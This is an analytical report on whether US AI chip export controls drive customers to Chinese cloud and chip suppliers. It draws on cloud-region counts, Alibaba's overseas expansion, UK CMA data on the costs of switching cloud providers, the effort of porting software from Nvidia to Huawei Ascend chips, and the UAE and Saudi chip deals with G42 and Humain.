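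*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) gives the Chinese companies a much larger share. It puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly 70% of the market for on-demand cloud infrastructure and says that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent controlled "much of the remaining 30%". That is probably far too high as a share of revenue, which Synergy puts at about 6%, but it is close to the Chinese companies' share of the data centres that the six companies run in third countries.

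*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, uses company websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region that the six companies offered in October 2023. It also records which of Nvidia's main AI chips customers could rent in each.

| | Cloud regions | With any of the Nvidia AI chips | With the A100 | With the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
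| Southeast Asia | 16 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |

All three African regions were in South Africa, and both of the Southeast Asian regions with A100s were in Singapore. The only region outside the United States with H100s was in the Netherlands. The researchers call countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", and those with older chips, more useful for running models, the "Compute South". Countries with neither are "Compute Deserts". The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions but none of these chips, which made it a Compute Desert in 2023.

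The researchers could not count the chips in each region, which the companies treat as highly confidential. They also considered only Nvidia chips, so a region equipped only with Huawei's Ascends would appear to have no AI chips. But the general pattern is probably right, and it predates the AI Diffusion Rule by more than a year. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that export controls on China cannot explain why other countries also had mostly older chips. They suggest, based on ten interviews with experts, that new chips may reach American data centres first, where demand was strongest, and spread from there. If a customer in Jakarta couldn't find an A100 nearby in 2023, the reason was probably commercial.

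### Who the customers are

Alibaba first went abroad largely to serve Chinese companies. One account describes Alibaba choosing countries with close trade links to China, especially in Southeast Asia, because Chinese companies wanted to use its services there. More than 100 Chinese software exporters were using Alibaba Cloud in 2017, according to research that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite.

TikTok, which was one of Alibaba Cloud's best-known customers, announced in 2021 that it was moving its non-China business from Alibaba's cloud to Amazon's under pressure from the US government.

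Alibaba does not appear to publish what share of its overseas customers are Chinese. A Chinese analyst, Chen Jing, told Ma that Chinese cloud companies were moving beyond "primarily serving Chinese businesses overseas" and competing for local ones. The customers Alibaba names in a press release are consistent with this, but the list does not show their share of the company's sales.

Alibaba Cloud's customers in Malaysia include TNG Digital, which runs a widely used payment app, and YTL AI Labs, which develops Malay-language models. YTL AI Labs has used Alibaba's cloud since September 2024, four months before the Diffusion Rule. Its European customers include the software company JetBrains and several marketing and design companies. Most of the European customers are using or testing Alibaba's AI models. This is a much smaller commitment than moving a company's databases to Alibaba, and a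 customer can easily do it while keeping everything else with Amazon.

The customers mostly cite price, choice and speed. The head of JetBrains said developers needed "the freedom to choose the tools and models that work best for them", and the head of Idea.ai, a Dutch design marketplace, mentioned cost. No one quoted at the Johor or Amsterdam openings complained about US export rules, but a company might well leave such a complaint out of a press release, particularly if it also buys from American suppliers.

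### Where American and Chinese companies build

Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to explain in a 2025 paper why some countries have mostly American data centres and others mostly Chinese ones. In October 2023, the six American and Chinese companies they studied had 526 availability zones: 73 in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories, including Hong Kong. American companies owned 219 of those 316, and Chinese companies owned 97.

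The researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds that a zone is American rather than Chinese vary with the characteristics of the host country. They included four:

- the ratio of its imports from the United States to its imports from China
- the same ratio for its exports
- whether it cooperates on security with the United States (as a NATO member or a designated ally) or with China (through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation)
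- whether it has been on the opposite side from either power in a militarised dispute since 1990

In a country that is average on all four measures (imports, exports, security cooperation and conflict), a given zone has about a 70% chance of being American under the model. If the country's imports shift towards the United States by one standard deviation, the chance rises to 78%. A shift of the same size towards security cooperation with the United States raises it to 76%, and one towards conflict with the United States lowers it to 61%. Exports made no clear difference.

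Malaysia and Thailand, which import far more from China than from the United States, had only Chinese cloud zones, while Switzerland, which imports more from the United States, had only American ones. Taiwan also had only American zones even though it imports much more from China, but it has an obvious reason to keep its data away from Chinese companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the host government's own choices matter more than pressure from Washington or Beijing. Countries in conflict with either power have fewer of its data centres, when they should have more if that power were forcing data centres on them.

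The results are fragile because they cover only 37 countries. When the researchers allowed for unexplained differences between countries, the estimates pointed in the same direction, but none of the four was statistically significant. The data also come from a single month, so they cannot show what happens in a country when its trade or alliances change. The model omits prices and export controls.

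Still, the study shows that Chinese companies already owned nearly a third of these zones, and all of those in Malaysia and Thailand, 15 months before BIS published the Diffusion Rule. The results also lend some support to the critics' reasoning, because they suggest that governments avoid a foreign power they distrust. However, a military dispute is a much stronger reason for distrust than an export licence.

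In contrast, Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese operators ran only 8% of the 775 data-centre projects they reviewed. The two studies looked for different things. Richardson and colleagues began by searching each country for "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up many government-backed projects and missed some ordinary commercial ones. For example, they found both American and Chinese operators in five countries, but Germany was not one of them, although Alibaba has had a cloud region in Frankfurt for years and American cloud companies are well established there.

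The Oxford count is therefore the better guide to where the six big companies are. But it includes only three cloud regions in Africa, so Richardson and colleagues' review is more informative about the smaller data centres there. Worldwide, they found eight countries where all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator was Chinese, and 26 where it was all American. In countries with both, American operators usually accounted for more of the money, though the shares were equal in Namibia.

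### Did growth follow the rules?

Most of Alibaba's expansion into new countries came before January 2025, so the Diffusion Rule cannot have caused it. The pace has picked up since. Alibaba added about 42 zones, including those in China, in the seven years to September 2025, or six a year. In the following 13 months it added 18.

That acceleration came after BIS had stopped enforcing the rule, so it is weak evidence for the critics. The whole cloud market was growing quickly, and in 2025 Alibaba announced it would invest $53 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure. A company spending that much would probably have opened more data centres whatever BIS did.

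Alibaba may also have decided on some of these data centres while the rule was still pending. It opened in Amsterdam 13 months after announcing that it would, and must have started planning earlier. The Johor and Paris regions opened in June 2026, about 17 months after BIS published the rule, so both could conceivably have been responses to it.

The countries Alibaba chose are therefore more informative than the dates of its expansion. The caps gave companies in tier-one countries little reason to leave American suppliers. If Alibaba had been following customers who feared the caps, it should have expanded mainly in tier-two countries.

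| Named in Alibaba's 2025 or 2026 plan | Countries |
|---|---|
| Tier one under the Diffusion Rule | Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| Tier two | Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |

Six of the eleven countries were in tier one, as were two of the three regions Alibaba opened between September 2025 and October 2026. We would not expect this if US caps were the main reason for Alibaba's growth. It does not rule out some effect in tier two, though, because tier-one countries are mostly rich, which is a good reason to build there regardless of the caps.

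American cloud companies were also expanding in Malaysia. None of the three biggest had a cloud region there in October 2023, but by November 2025 Microsoft had one and planned to enlarge it. Malaysian customers who previously had to use a Chinese company to keep their data in the country now had more choice, despite ten months of argument about American reliability.

It is too early to judge the effect of the 2026 remote-access rule, which has been in force for just over two weeks. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers 11 days after the rule took effect, but it had announced the launch date on 18 September, as Ma reported. Alibaba's latest plan also predates the rule. Both companies may have expected the rule, since the US government was openly considering limits on remote access in August. A data centre that Alibaba decides to build because of the rule may not open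 until 2028, so new contracts will be an earlier sign of its effect than new cloud regions.

Opening dates have other limits as evidence. A new region shows that Alibaba expects customers, but they could be Chinese companies, businesses new to the cloud, or companies that also use Microsoft. US controls on China itself may even explain some of the growth, because a Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia chips at home has a reason to rent computing in Malaysia. American policy would then have enlarged a Chinese cloud without any Malaysian customer switching to it.

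The dates also cannot show how customers would have responded to an actual shortage, because BIS did not enforce the caps. They are evidence only about how customers respond to uncertainty.

### Other reasons for the growth

Much of Alibaba's early growth in Southeast Asia probably came from Chinese companies expanding abroad. This explanation fits Alibaba's choice of countries and the link between Chinese imports and Chinese data centres. It is less convincing for Paris and Amsterdam, where Alibaba emphasises local demand.

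In some countries, Alibaba may have won customers simply by arriving first. Digital News Asia noted that Alibaba's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia made it an easy choice for industries whose regulators restrict where companies store data. A Malaysian bank that chose Alibaba in 2018 for that reason was not rejecting an equivalent American offer.

Price is a plausible reason for the expansion almost everywhere. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese digital infrastructure tends to be cheaper, which matters a lot to governments in poorer countries. Chen thinks customers in Southeast Asia mainly want "cost-effective cloud services". But nobody seems to have compared what customers in these countries pay, after discounts, for the same computing from Alibaba and Amazon.

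Chinese state support could be one reason for low prices. Under the Digital Silk Road, a programme to promote Chinese technology abroad, Beijing has offered companies cheap export credit and foreign governments political favours. According to research cited by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, Beijing sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila even while Chinese and Philippine ships were clashing at sea. Their regression suggests that such cases are unusual. But state support may also increase a country's trade with China, and their model would then attribute the effect of that support to trade.

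Telecoms contracts matter more for Huawei, which built mobile networks in many countries before it sold cloud computing there. A government that already relies on Huawei's engineers may find it easier to buy its cloud services. Alibaba expanded without a telecoms business, so such contracts cannot fully explain the growth of Chinese cloud companies. A Chinese cloud company can also work with a local telecoms operator. In September 2026, ByteDance's cloud business announced a Saudi cloud region that will use data centres owned by Mobily, a local operator.

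Another explanation is that some customers want a second supplier, as Huawei's chairman says many do. This is closest to the critics' argument, but customers have reasons to hedge besides unpredictable export rules. IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a survey in which 60% of British industry leaders were concerned about relying on American clouds. Britain was in tier one, so chip caps are unlikely to be their main worry. They may be thinking of American laws on access to data, or of relations with Washington. Customers with those concerns could also choose a European or local company, and would have to trust Beijing more than Washington to prefer Alibaba.

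## How hard it is to change cloud or chip supplier

Most of Alibaba's named European customers are trying out its AI models, which commits them to very little. The substitution argument holds only if some customers leave their American suppliers rather than accept US terms, and whether they do depends on how hard it is to leave.

### How many customers leave

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined switching between cloud providers in an inquiry that ended in July 2025. Less than 1% of customers change provider each year, according to its *Summary of final decision* (2025).

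The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained customer names and annual spending from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. It counted a customer as having switched if its spending with one of them fell by 85% in a year and its spending with the others rose by at least 60% of the decrease. In 2022 only 41 of 47,031 customers met both conditions, and they moved 0.13% of the three companies' revenue, according to the CMA's *Appendix H*.

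The true switching rate is higher because the CMA missed customers whose names differed between the companies' records and large customers that took more than a year to move. It also had no data from other providers, so a customer that left Amazon for Alibaba or Huawei would not be counted as switching. But even ten times the measured rate would be less than 1%.

A low switching rate doesn't prove that leaving is hard, because customers may be content. The research firm Jigsaw interviewed IT managers at 50 British companies for the CMA in early 2024. Most saw no strong reason to leave their supplier, according to its *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research* (2024). One Microsoft customer called moving "a good seven figure project" and said only something dramatic would justify it, such as Chinese owners buying Microsoft and shutting the service down.

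These customers were weighing ordinary complaints about price and service. Their behaviour is a reasonable guide to how customers would respond to a compliance burden, but not to what they would do if they could no longer buy what they needed.

### What it costs to leave a cloud

Cloud companies let customers bring data in for free and charge them to take it out. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists Amazon's first paid tier at $0.09 per gigabyte in Virginia and $0.12 in Singapore. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out at those prices would cost $90,000 to $120,000, before any volume discount.

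Customers seldom treat these fees as the main obstacle. One told the CMA that the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and another said they were not among its top five considerations when thinking about a move. Customers with petabytes of stored data were more worried, according to the CMA's *Appendix O*.

Rewriting software is a bigger problem. A company that rents only basic machines and storage can move fairly easily. But most companies also use the provider's own databases, login systems and analytics tools, and programs that rely on those will not run elsewhere without changes. One healthcare company told Jigsaw that software it moved from Microsoft's cloud to IBM's failed because some components it depended on differed, though the software was in theory the same.

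Staff have to learn the new system too. An online retailer that expected its move to take one month needed about three, partly because "you have to learn an entirely new language". A media company that left Amazon for Google needed four months and lost two months of work on its own products, even though Google helped pay for consultants. The whole process may take a start-up a few weeks and a large, established company years.

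A bank or hospital that moves from, say, Amazon's cloud to Alibaba's also has to get its systems approved again, because the access controls and records checked in its earlier security audit will have changed. An IT manager in financial services told Jigsaw that authentication, audits, logging and monitoring all differ between clouds.

Many large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. The longest contracts run for six to eight years at Amazon and eight to ten at Microsoft, according to the CMA's *Appendix V*. Some customers move extra work onto a cloud just to reach the target. The CMA decided that these agreements do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals can profitably compete against them. They still affect when customers switch, since leaving is cheaper once a contract ends.

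To avoid downtime, companies usually run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one, so they pay two cloud bills for months.

Some of these costs are probably falling. The CMA's spending data stop in 2023, before AI agents could do much of a software engineer's work. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching easier, "at least to a degree". Although these agents can rewrite programs, they can't shorten contracts or make banking regulators act faster.

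### The European limits on switching charges

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) deals mainly with the fees for switching cloud suppliers. Since January 2024, cloud companies have not been allowed to charge a departing customer more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they cannot charge for switching at all. Customers can give two months' notice and should normally be able to complete the move within another 30 days, according to PYMNTS.

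The ban on switching charges has large gaps. It covers data-transfer fees but not ordinary service fees or penalties for ending a contract early (DLA Piper, 2025). Customers will still pay for their own migration work, and possibly for transferring data while they use two clouds in parallel, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. Lawyers disagree on whether the Act lets a customer end a fixed-term contract early. In *EU Digital Omnibus package proposes amendments to Data Act*, Greenberg Traurig calls the rules on this point confusing and expects the doubt to last until the courts or official guidance settle it.

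In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (2026), Luke Hogg and Sophia Bulla of the Foundation for American Innovation call ending transfer fees "benignly unproductive" and say they would rather break up the bundles in which the largest providers sell their services. The CMA's interviews also suggest that ending the fees would do little, since customers complained much more about rewriting software than about fees.

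The law does not cover a bank in Jakarta, and providers may not offer the same relief outside the EU. IBM planned to offer its at-cost rate to customers in the EU but not in Britain, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. Amazon runs a free switching programme worldwide, so the Jakarta bank may avoid the fee anyway. But in 2026 Amazon extended the time allowed for a free move from 90 to 180 days only for British customers.

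### From Britain to Malaysia

The CMA's findings describe rich markets where the three largest American providers are well established. Switching providers may cost less in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa, where many organisations have used the cloud for less time and have less to move. Engineers in Jakarta or Nairobi also earn less than those in London, so rewriting software is cheaper there.

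Other local differences make leaving a provider harder. Data transfer fees are a third higher in Singapore than in Virginia. It may be difficult to hire engineers who know two clouds in places where few know even one well. If only one provider has data centres in a country, a customer that leaves it may have to move its data abroad, which the customer's regulator may forbid.

Alibaba's customer list includes Malaysian companies, so businesses in the region do buy from Chinese clouds, but the list doesn't show whether any of them left an American one. TikTok moved from Alibaba to American cloud companies under pressure from the US government. A company will accept a very expensive move if the alternative is losing a major market, but Malaysian banks have not faced a comparable threat from US compliance rules.

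### Changing the chips

A company that buys its own accelerators faces a different obstacle in CUDA, Nvidia's software between an AI program and the chip. CUDA includes a programming language, a system for running programs, and libraries of routines that Nvidia has tuned for common tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI developers never write CUDA code because they use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines for them.

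Huawei's CANN has the same layers. *MindVL* (2025), which describes an AI model trained on Huawei's chips, matches them one by one, from the driver up to the libraries. Huawei also supplies an adapter that lets PyTorch programs use Ascend chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's own system, calls moving existing programs "almost friction-free".

Moving a program from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips may take little work if the program uses only standard routines. The developer installs the adapter, points the program at the new chip, and checks that the answers match. If CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips, lacks a routine, or the program includes code written specifically for Nvidia chips, an engineer has to write a replacement. The program then needs tuning, because it may work on an Ascend but still run slowly.

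The most detailed account of what goes wrong is *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026). Zheng Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two large models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One graded the answers of 20 other AI models, and the other answered questions about images.

Neither model would start without changes to Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Yu needed twelve patches in all. One fault appeared only when the first real request arrived. Another corrupted the model's output without an error message, which is worse than a crash because it may go unnoticed. Yu also had to turn off several features that speed up the models, and the chips sometimes failed under heavy use and needed a restart.

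Both models worked in the end, and the image model scored at least as well as the reference version. Yu had also chosen difficult cases. Several faults arose only because the image model was too large to split across the chips in the usual way, so Huawei's standard set-up for text had never triggered them. A ministry running a common text model would probably have fewer problems, and one renting a finished chatbot would have none of this work.

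Reports on training are mixed too. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B chips after turning off one unsupported PyTorch feature and making a few other changes. But the model was one of Huawei's own, which presumably helped. The *MindVL* team found that adapting software written for Nvidia brought "high costs and performance losses", so it built a separate training framework for Ascend. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a much larger model suggests that the difficulty grows with scale.

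AI may also reduce the work of switching chips. *TrainBridge* (2026) describes moving five training programs from Nvidia chips to the Ascend 910C and using AI agents to speed them up. One of the programs trains a small language model, and its new version had to match the original's accuracy at the same point in training. If agents can do this reliably, CUDA will tie customers to Nvidia much less than it has.

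### Three customers

The costs of changing supplier are very different for a bank, a ministry and a start-up. In these examples an engineer costs $50,000 a year. Most of the other figures are guesses, so only their relative size matters.

The bank keeps a petabyte of data on an American cloud in Singapore and spends $3 million a year there. It is thinking of moving everything to Alibaba.

| Cost to the bank | Low | High |
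|---|---|---|
| Data transfer: free, or at list price | $0 | $120,000 |
| Rewriting and testing: 10 engineers for a year, or 20 for 18 months | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Running both clouds: three or six months of the old bill | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Retraining and security approval | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Unused spending commitment: none, or half a year's bill | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Total | $1,350,000 | $4,920,000 |

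Data transfer is at most a few per cent of the total. If Alibaba were 20% cheaper, the bank would save $600,000 a year and recover the cost of moving in roughly two to eight years. It might well move, but because of the lower price.

Now suppose that Alibaba charges what the American provider originally charged, but the American provider has raised its prices by 5% to cover the cost of complying with US rules. The bank would save $150,000 a year by leaving, and would need between nine and 33 years to recover the cost of switching. Because it only rents, it has no paperwork of its own to avoid by switching. It is very hard to believe that compliance costs would drive a customer like this to a Chinese cloud.

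The ministry is buying its first training cluster, for $5 million. It has no old programs to rewrite and no data stored with a cloud provider. If it chooses Ascend chips, getting its software working might take three engineers three months, or five engineers six months, which would cost $37,500 to $125,000. The machines would sit idle during that time. If they last five years, each idle month wastes about $83,000 of the purchase price, so three to six months would waste $250,000 to $500,000. Together, these costs come to 6% to 13% of the cluster's price, though Nvidia chips would also need some of that setup time.

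This is small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. The higher cost of computing on Ascend chips is a much better reason to prefer Nvidia. But if the ministry is in Malaysia, it now needs a US licence for advanced Nvidia chips. Waiting six months for the licence would delay its project as much as the slower of the two Ascend set-ups. Paperwork could therefore affect this purchase if Huawei has chips to sell.

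The start-up sells a writing assistant and pays $5,000 a month to use an American company's model over the internet. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so an engineer can switch to a different model by changing an address, a password and a model name. Checking that the answers are still good takes longer. Two engineers working for one or two weeks would cost about $2,000 to $4,000, which the start-up would recover within two months if the new model were half the price.

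A start-up that can switch cloud providers quickly can switch back just as quickly, so the new provider could easily lose its business. The start-up also does not need a Chinese cloud to use Chinese models, because American clouds offer them too.

### New projects and second suppliers

The ministry and the start-up can move cheaply because neither has built much on its current supplier. Cloud companies compete mainly for customers who are moving to the cloud for the first time, according to the *Cloud services market study final report* from Ofcom, the communications regulator whose study led to the CMA's inquiry.

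Chinese providers could therefore gain market share without persuading anyone to leave their current supplier. More than a third of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was growth from a year earlier. Much of this growth came from customers buying more of what they already had, and Amazon and Microsoft have a strong advantage in those sales. But a first AI project is often separate from a company's older systems. One British start-up told Jigsaw that it rented AI chips from several clouds at once and used software to choose between them by price and availability.

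Customers are also much more willing to add a supplier than to drop one. In 2023, 7.5% of the customers in the CMA's *Appendix I* data used at least two of the three big American clouds, and they accounted for 40.8% of spending. Only about 2% of the smallest customers did this, compared with 50% to 60% of those spending more than $20 million a year.

The 7.5% includes companies that added a second cloud long ago, so comparing it directly with the 0.1% who switch in a year would be misleading. The yearly change is a fairer comparison. If the customer totals in the two analyses match, the number of customers using two or more clouds rose by roughly 400 between 2021 and 2022, about ten times the number who switched.

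Customers that use two clouds usually spend about 80% of their cloud budget with one and 20% with the other, and they often don't connect the two. One transport company told Jigsaw that it ran its ticketing on Amazon and its older systems on Microsoft, and that the two never exchanged data. Connecting them would have meant paying continual data transfer fees. Another customer said those fees were ten times what it would pay to switch suppliers.

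When a bank in Jakarta or Riyadh signs with Huawei Cloud, it has most likely given Huawei one new project and kept the rest where it was. The American provider loses some growth, but its existing revenue is fairly safe.

The American trade association CCIA warned in 2025 that strict US rules might let foreign competitors fill the gap left by US suppliers. In October 2026, its European branch published an estimate that a proposed EU law would cost €115 billion over a decade as governments and companies moved their systems and rewrote software, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). The association has an interest in both conclusions, but they are compatible if customers choose freely for new projects and are stuck with most of their existing systems.

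Adding a second supplier is harder with chips. An operator that adds Ascend chips to its Nvidia ones has to maintain two versions of its software, and patches like Yu's may need redoing whenever Huawei updates its software. An operator that rents out bare machines can leave this work to its customers, but some of them will then prefer another provider.

A cloud customer can hedge against future US limits fairly cheaply by putting one new project on a Chinese cloud and avoiding services that only one provider offers. This hedge would save little money for a customer whose only complaint is the current cost of compliance.

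## The Gulf: US chips in exchange for distance from China

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, already had Chinese suppliers in October 2023, when BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf. Within months it was cutting off those suppliers rather than buying more from them. The Saudi company Humain later promised not to buy from Huawei.

### G42 gives up Huawei

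Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs and controls G42. The company had links with Huawei, ByteDance and the biotech firm BGI Genomics. The New York Times reported on its Chinese ties in November 2023, and weeks later G42 announced it was ending them. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) quotes its chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying at the time, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 was also selling its stakes in Chinese companies in return for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia's chips.

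In April 2024, Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. SiliconANGLE (2024) cited reports that the deal required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure. The Financial Express reported that G42 would also stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment. Smith later attacked the AI Diffusion Rule for its caps, which differed from the conditions G42 had accepted.

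The two companies also signed a binding agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer identity checks. G42 also had to replace working equipment and sell investments, so its compliance burden was much heavier than most cloud customers will face.

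At first, many of the chips went to Microsoft rather than G42. Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licences for the UAE under Biden, and it used them to install the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 6,800 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). Emirati customers could rent American computing from Microsoft, roughly as CSIS's Barath Harithas expected in countries where local operators could not get chips.

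### The 2025 deals

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week that BIS said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, he attended the unveiling of the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest such project outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI (G42, 2025). Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was to receive 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

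In return for American chips, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). In October 2025, Tareq Amin, chief executive of the Saudi AI company Humain, said he had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment (Bloomberg, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025).

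Three weeks later, the Commerce Department authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them, and officials declined to give Hawkins details for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Outsiders therefore know much more about the 2024 agreement with Microsoft than about the conditions on these far larger sales.

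For G42, the deal may not have been much of an improvement on the Diffusion Rule, which it replaced. The deal's 35,000 GB300s match about 133,000 H100s by TPP. The rule would have allowed all the unvalidated buyers in the UAE together 50,000 H100s over three years, but G42 might have gained validated status, which would have allowed it more than 250,000 by late 2026. It had already removed its Huawei hardware, the kind of step BIS wanted from companies seeking that status.

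The authorisation also capped the number of chips. Earlier the same day, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as the department approved. Humain presumably meant to spread those purchases over several years, and there is no sign that it asked Huawei for the rest.

### Deliveries, and a further relaxation

The UAE said in about May 2026 that the first batch of authorised chips had arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The chips will go into a very large building programme that includes Stargate UAE. The research firm TrendForce estimates that Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts have room for about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about a third of that space.

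UAE Preferred gave the third quarter of 2026 as the opening date for those 200 megawatts. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them only as expected to operate in 2026. Any delay may be due more to war than to US paperwork. After Iranian attacks, the UAE began revising its plans for the campus, according to Cornwell and colleagues. It will probably spread the data centres around the country, and may protect them with air defences and build some underground.

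In Saudi Arabia, Humain was serving customers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain and Nvidia announced a plan in October for about 27,000 more accelerators, starting in the fourth quarter. The accelerators would use up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

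Much of the Gulf's demand for chips comes from American companies. OpenAI will use Stargate UAE, and Elon Musk has announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. If US terms get stricter, American AI companies are very unlikely to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips and would build somewhere else instead. A Gulf company's warning that it might have to buy Chinese chips is therefore plausible only for the computing that it and its local customers would use.

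BIS relaxed its terms for the UAE again on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that no longer need a licence for advanced chips there: Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other Emirati companies still need a licence but can apply to join the list. BIS kept its separate controls on end uses, so G42 would presumably still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

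BIS estimated that the change would eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Those figures cover only the forms, which were a small part of the burden because security measures cost far more. G42 gained much more from no longer facing uncertainty over BIS approval. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official says the new arrangement leaves no room for debate within the administration about such exports.

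The exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the two will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. G42, which once relied on Huawei, may therefore become an American company to keep buying from Nvidia.

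### Chinese companies in the same countries

Chinese cloud companies still operate in the Gulf. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in 2023, and Alibaba sells cloud services there through a joint venture with the telecoms company STC. In the UAE, Alibaba opened a second Dubai data centre five months after the government agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and it plans to expand further.

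At LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, in September 2026, ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, announced that it would build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi operator Mobily. Tencent and other Chinese companies also announced investments, ranging from AI infrastructure to manufacturing, according to *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026). Humain's promise evidently does not bind Mobily. Both governments seem to keep a few AI companies away from Huawei while letting other companies buy ordinary cloud services from any supplier.

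The Middle East Broadcasting Networks, which the US government set up, has counted dozens of agreements with Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that the largest with a disclosed value is a $206 million joint venture announced in 2022 by the facial-recognition company SenseTime. The chips the United States authorised for G42 alone were worth about $1 billion, according to an estimate in LexisNexis (2025), and Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029.

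These amounts are not strictly comparable. A joint venture is not a purchase of chips, Microsoft's total includes running costs, and the terms of many Chinese agreements are undisclosed, so one of them could be larger than SenseTime's. The deals differ more clearly in purpose, since Lee found that much of the Chinese activity was in surveillance and smart-city projects rather than the most advanced computing. For example, Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop AI that could read Arabic script and process Arabic speech, and Alibaba works on smart-city projects. Neither company was supplying something that Nvidia had been forbidden to sell.

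Some of these agreements, including Huawei's and SenseTime's, also predate the October 2023 licence requirement, so US chip controls cannot explain them. The BytePlus cloud could be a better example of substitution, but Mobily had plenty of other reasons to want a partner with money to invest, and nobody appears to have reported that Mobily was refused American chips.

### Better chips or a better bargain?

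Gulf buyers may have accepted Washington's conditions because American chips were much better than anything Huawei could deliver. Or they may have used the possibility of buying from Huawei to get chips that Washington would otherwise have refused them. In that case, the argument that US rules drive customers to Chinese suppliers could be influential even if no customer ever switched, because the fear of losing customers would have been enough to make Washington soften its terms.

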